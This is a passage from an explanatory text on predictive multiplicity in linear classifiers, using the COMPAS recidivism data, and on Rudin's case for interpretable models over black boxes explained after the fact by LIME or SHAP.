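Lipton counts provable convergence to a unique solution as an advantage of linear models. With the 0-1 loss, exact fitting guarantees only the lowest number of training errors, and different weights can achieve it. A doctor who used two such classifiers to judge which feature mattered more could therefore get a different answer from each.

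### Near-equal rules that disagree about people

The three hospital rules make the same predictions for the patients in the data. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied the more serious case where equally good rules give the same person different predictions. They call this predictive multiplicity.

The simplest example is the four-corner pattern with 25 people at each corner. Four linear classifiers make the minimum of 25 errors, each by getting a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and the prediction for every person depends on which of the four an analyst chooses.

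Marx and colleagues start from the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, h₀, and allow a tolerance ε. The competing models are all linear classifiers whose training error rate is at most ε higher than that of h₀. Two measures then describe the disagreement:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one competing model reverses the prediction of h₀.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that a switch from h₀ to a single competing model would reverse.

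Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, because different models can reverse the predictions for different people. In the four-corner example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

A mixed-integer solver can compute both discrepancy and ambiguity. For discrepancy, it looks for the competing model that disagrees with h₀ most often. For ambiguity, it takes each person in turn and finds the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction. Among the hospital's eight patients, any linear rule that predicts a return for patient 8 makes at least two errors, one more than the minimum. Any linear rule that predicts no return for patient 5 makes at least three, because patient 5 lies exactly halfway between patients 6 and 7. With a tolerance of one error above the minimum, patient 8 counts towards ambiguity and patient 5 does not.

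Accuracy limits how much two rules can disagree. Whenever they give a person different predictions, one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more times than their total number of errors. So discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the error rate of h₀.

Marx and colleagues applied these measures to eight data sets on recidivism, meaning rearrest or a similar failure after release. One contains 5,380 records that the news organisation ProPublica collected to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The best linear classifier has a training error rate of 32.7% on this data set, so discrepancy could be as high as 66.4% at a tolerance of one percentage point. They found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets.

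A one-point difference in accuracy is too small to justify choosing one model over another. The COMPAS test set has about 1,076 records, so chance alone typically shifts a measured error rate by 1.4 percentage points. The next table compares the best classifier with two competing models that both reverse its prediction of rearrest for one person.

| | Best classifier | Competitor with equal error | Competitor that disagrees most |
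|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 32.7% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Test error | 33.4% | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| Age 25 or under | +0.5 | +10.3 | +7.7 |
| Age 46 or over | −16.4 | −9.9 | −7.8 |
| Female | −16.3 | −9.7 | −7.6 |
| Two or more prior offences | +16.4 | +19.8 | +7.4 |
| Five or more prior offences | +16.6 | +10.1 | +7.8 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.5 |

The first two classifiers make the same prediction for almost everyone. But if a 22-year-old asked whether their youth counted against them, someone reading one classifier would say "hardly at all", while someone reading the other would say "a good deal". Each answer would accurately describe the classifier in use, but it wouldn't justify using that classifier.

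Ambiguous predictions can also be more common for one racial group than another. On a second COMPAS data set, about violent crime, 72.9% of African Americans had an ambiguous prediction, compared with 37.2% of white people.

Because h₀ is provably optimal, poor fitting can't explain the disagreement. Marx and colleagues conclude that removing it requires different data, another class of models or added constraints. Looking for the fairest of the near-equal models may still leave many candidates. On the COMPAS data, 102 competing models were within one percentage point of the best on a measure of fairness between racial groups. Marx and colleagues advise developers to report multiplicity alongside test error, to consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, and in some cases not to deploy a model.

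*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found multiplicity beyond the 0-1 loss, in models that predict risks, again with large differences between groups. In one rearrest data set, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) points out that the exact programs written by Marx and colleagues are slow and work only for linear classifiers.

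### Explaining a black box instead

Rudin holds that interpretable models can serve in high-stakes decisions where black boxes cannot. One reason is that a readable model often loses little or no accuracy on noisy tabular data, and the previous section gave the evidence for this. The other reason concerns the usual alternative, keeping the black box and explaining its predictions afterwards.

Two popular tools for this are LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Garouani, Mothe and colleagues report critics' complaints that such methods only approximate the black box and that attackers can manipulate them. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be misleading or unstable. Lipton adds that developers who tune explanations to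 satisfy users may produce plausible but false ones.

The two-drug example shows how an explanation can mislead without anyone intending it. Suppose a black box has learned the pattern perfectly and predicts a return for patients who take exactly one drug. One common explanation plots the average prediction for each value of a feature. Half the patients take drug B, whether or not they take drug A, so the average prediction is 50% with drug A and 50% without it. The same is true of drug B. The plots make both drugs look irrelevant, although the prediction depends only on them.

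Defenders of black boxes reply that people can test explanations. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned each explanation into a model by adding up the effects it assigns to the features, then measured how well that model reproduced the black box's predictions on new data. Scrambling the explanations made the predictions match much less closely, so the test does depend on what the explanations contain. They also compared both sets of predictions with the true outcomes. The next table gives the AUC averaged over their classification data sets, with the black-box figure also averaged over four kinds of model.

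| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Model built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Model built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. The readable additive model is somewhat less accurate than the black box, and the SHAP explanations convey nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model does, so they think a hospital could keep the more accurate model and lose little understanding. The difference in accuracy isn't trivial. Given one patient who returns and one who doesn't, the additive model ranks the pair wrongly 10% of the time and the black box 8.3%. Lipton makes the related point that, in medicine, winning doctors' trust with a transparent model could conflict with the longer-term aim of better care.

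In the same study, however, the model built from SHAP, the best of the four methods tested, reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions. Much of the rest comes from combinations of features, which a sum of separate effects can't express. A patient who disputes a black box's prediction may therefore receive reasons that don't add up to it, whereas the reasons given for an additive or linear model's prediction are the terms used to calculate it. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their figures don't settle questions about auditing or people's ability to contest decisions, and that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a person.

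The linear model in this comparison was fitted by least squares, so the study doesn't measure what exact fitting could add. Exact fitting might not improve AUC much anyway, because it minimises classification errors, while AUC measures how well a model ranks cases.

### Which benefits need an exact search

Rudin's preference for readable models mostly does not depend on exact linear classifiers. Anyone can redo the sum in a logistic regression, question its inputs and notice a coefficient with a suspicious sign, without needing a second model to explain it. The New York engineers had all of these benefits with ordinary logistic regression. For a hospital that needs probabilities or confidence intervals, logistic regression is easier to interpret than an exact linear classifier.

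Exact optimisation matters when a model has to be very short, as the scoring rules showed, and when someone makes a claim about every linear classifier, such as "no linear rule makes fewer than 30% errors" or "no rule of similar accuracy would have released this person". Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity on the COMPAS data by fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, and found an ambiguity of 10%. With the exact solver, they found 44%. A court that relied on the regressions could have wrongly told about a third of the defendants that every comparably accurate linear rule would give them the same prediction.
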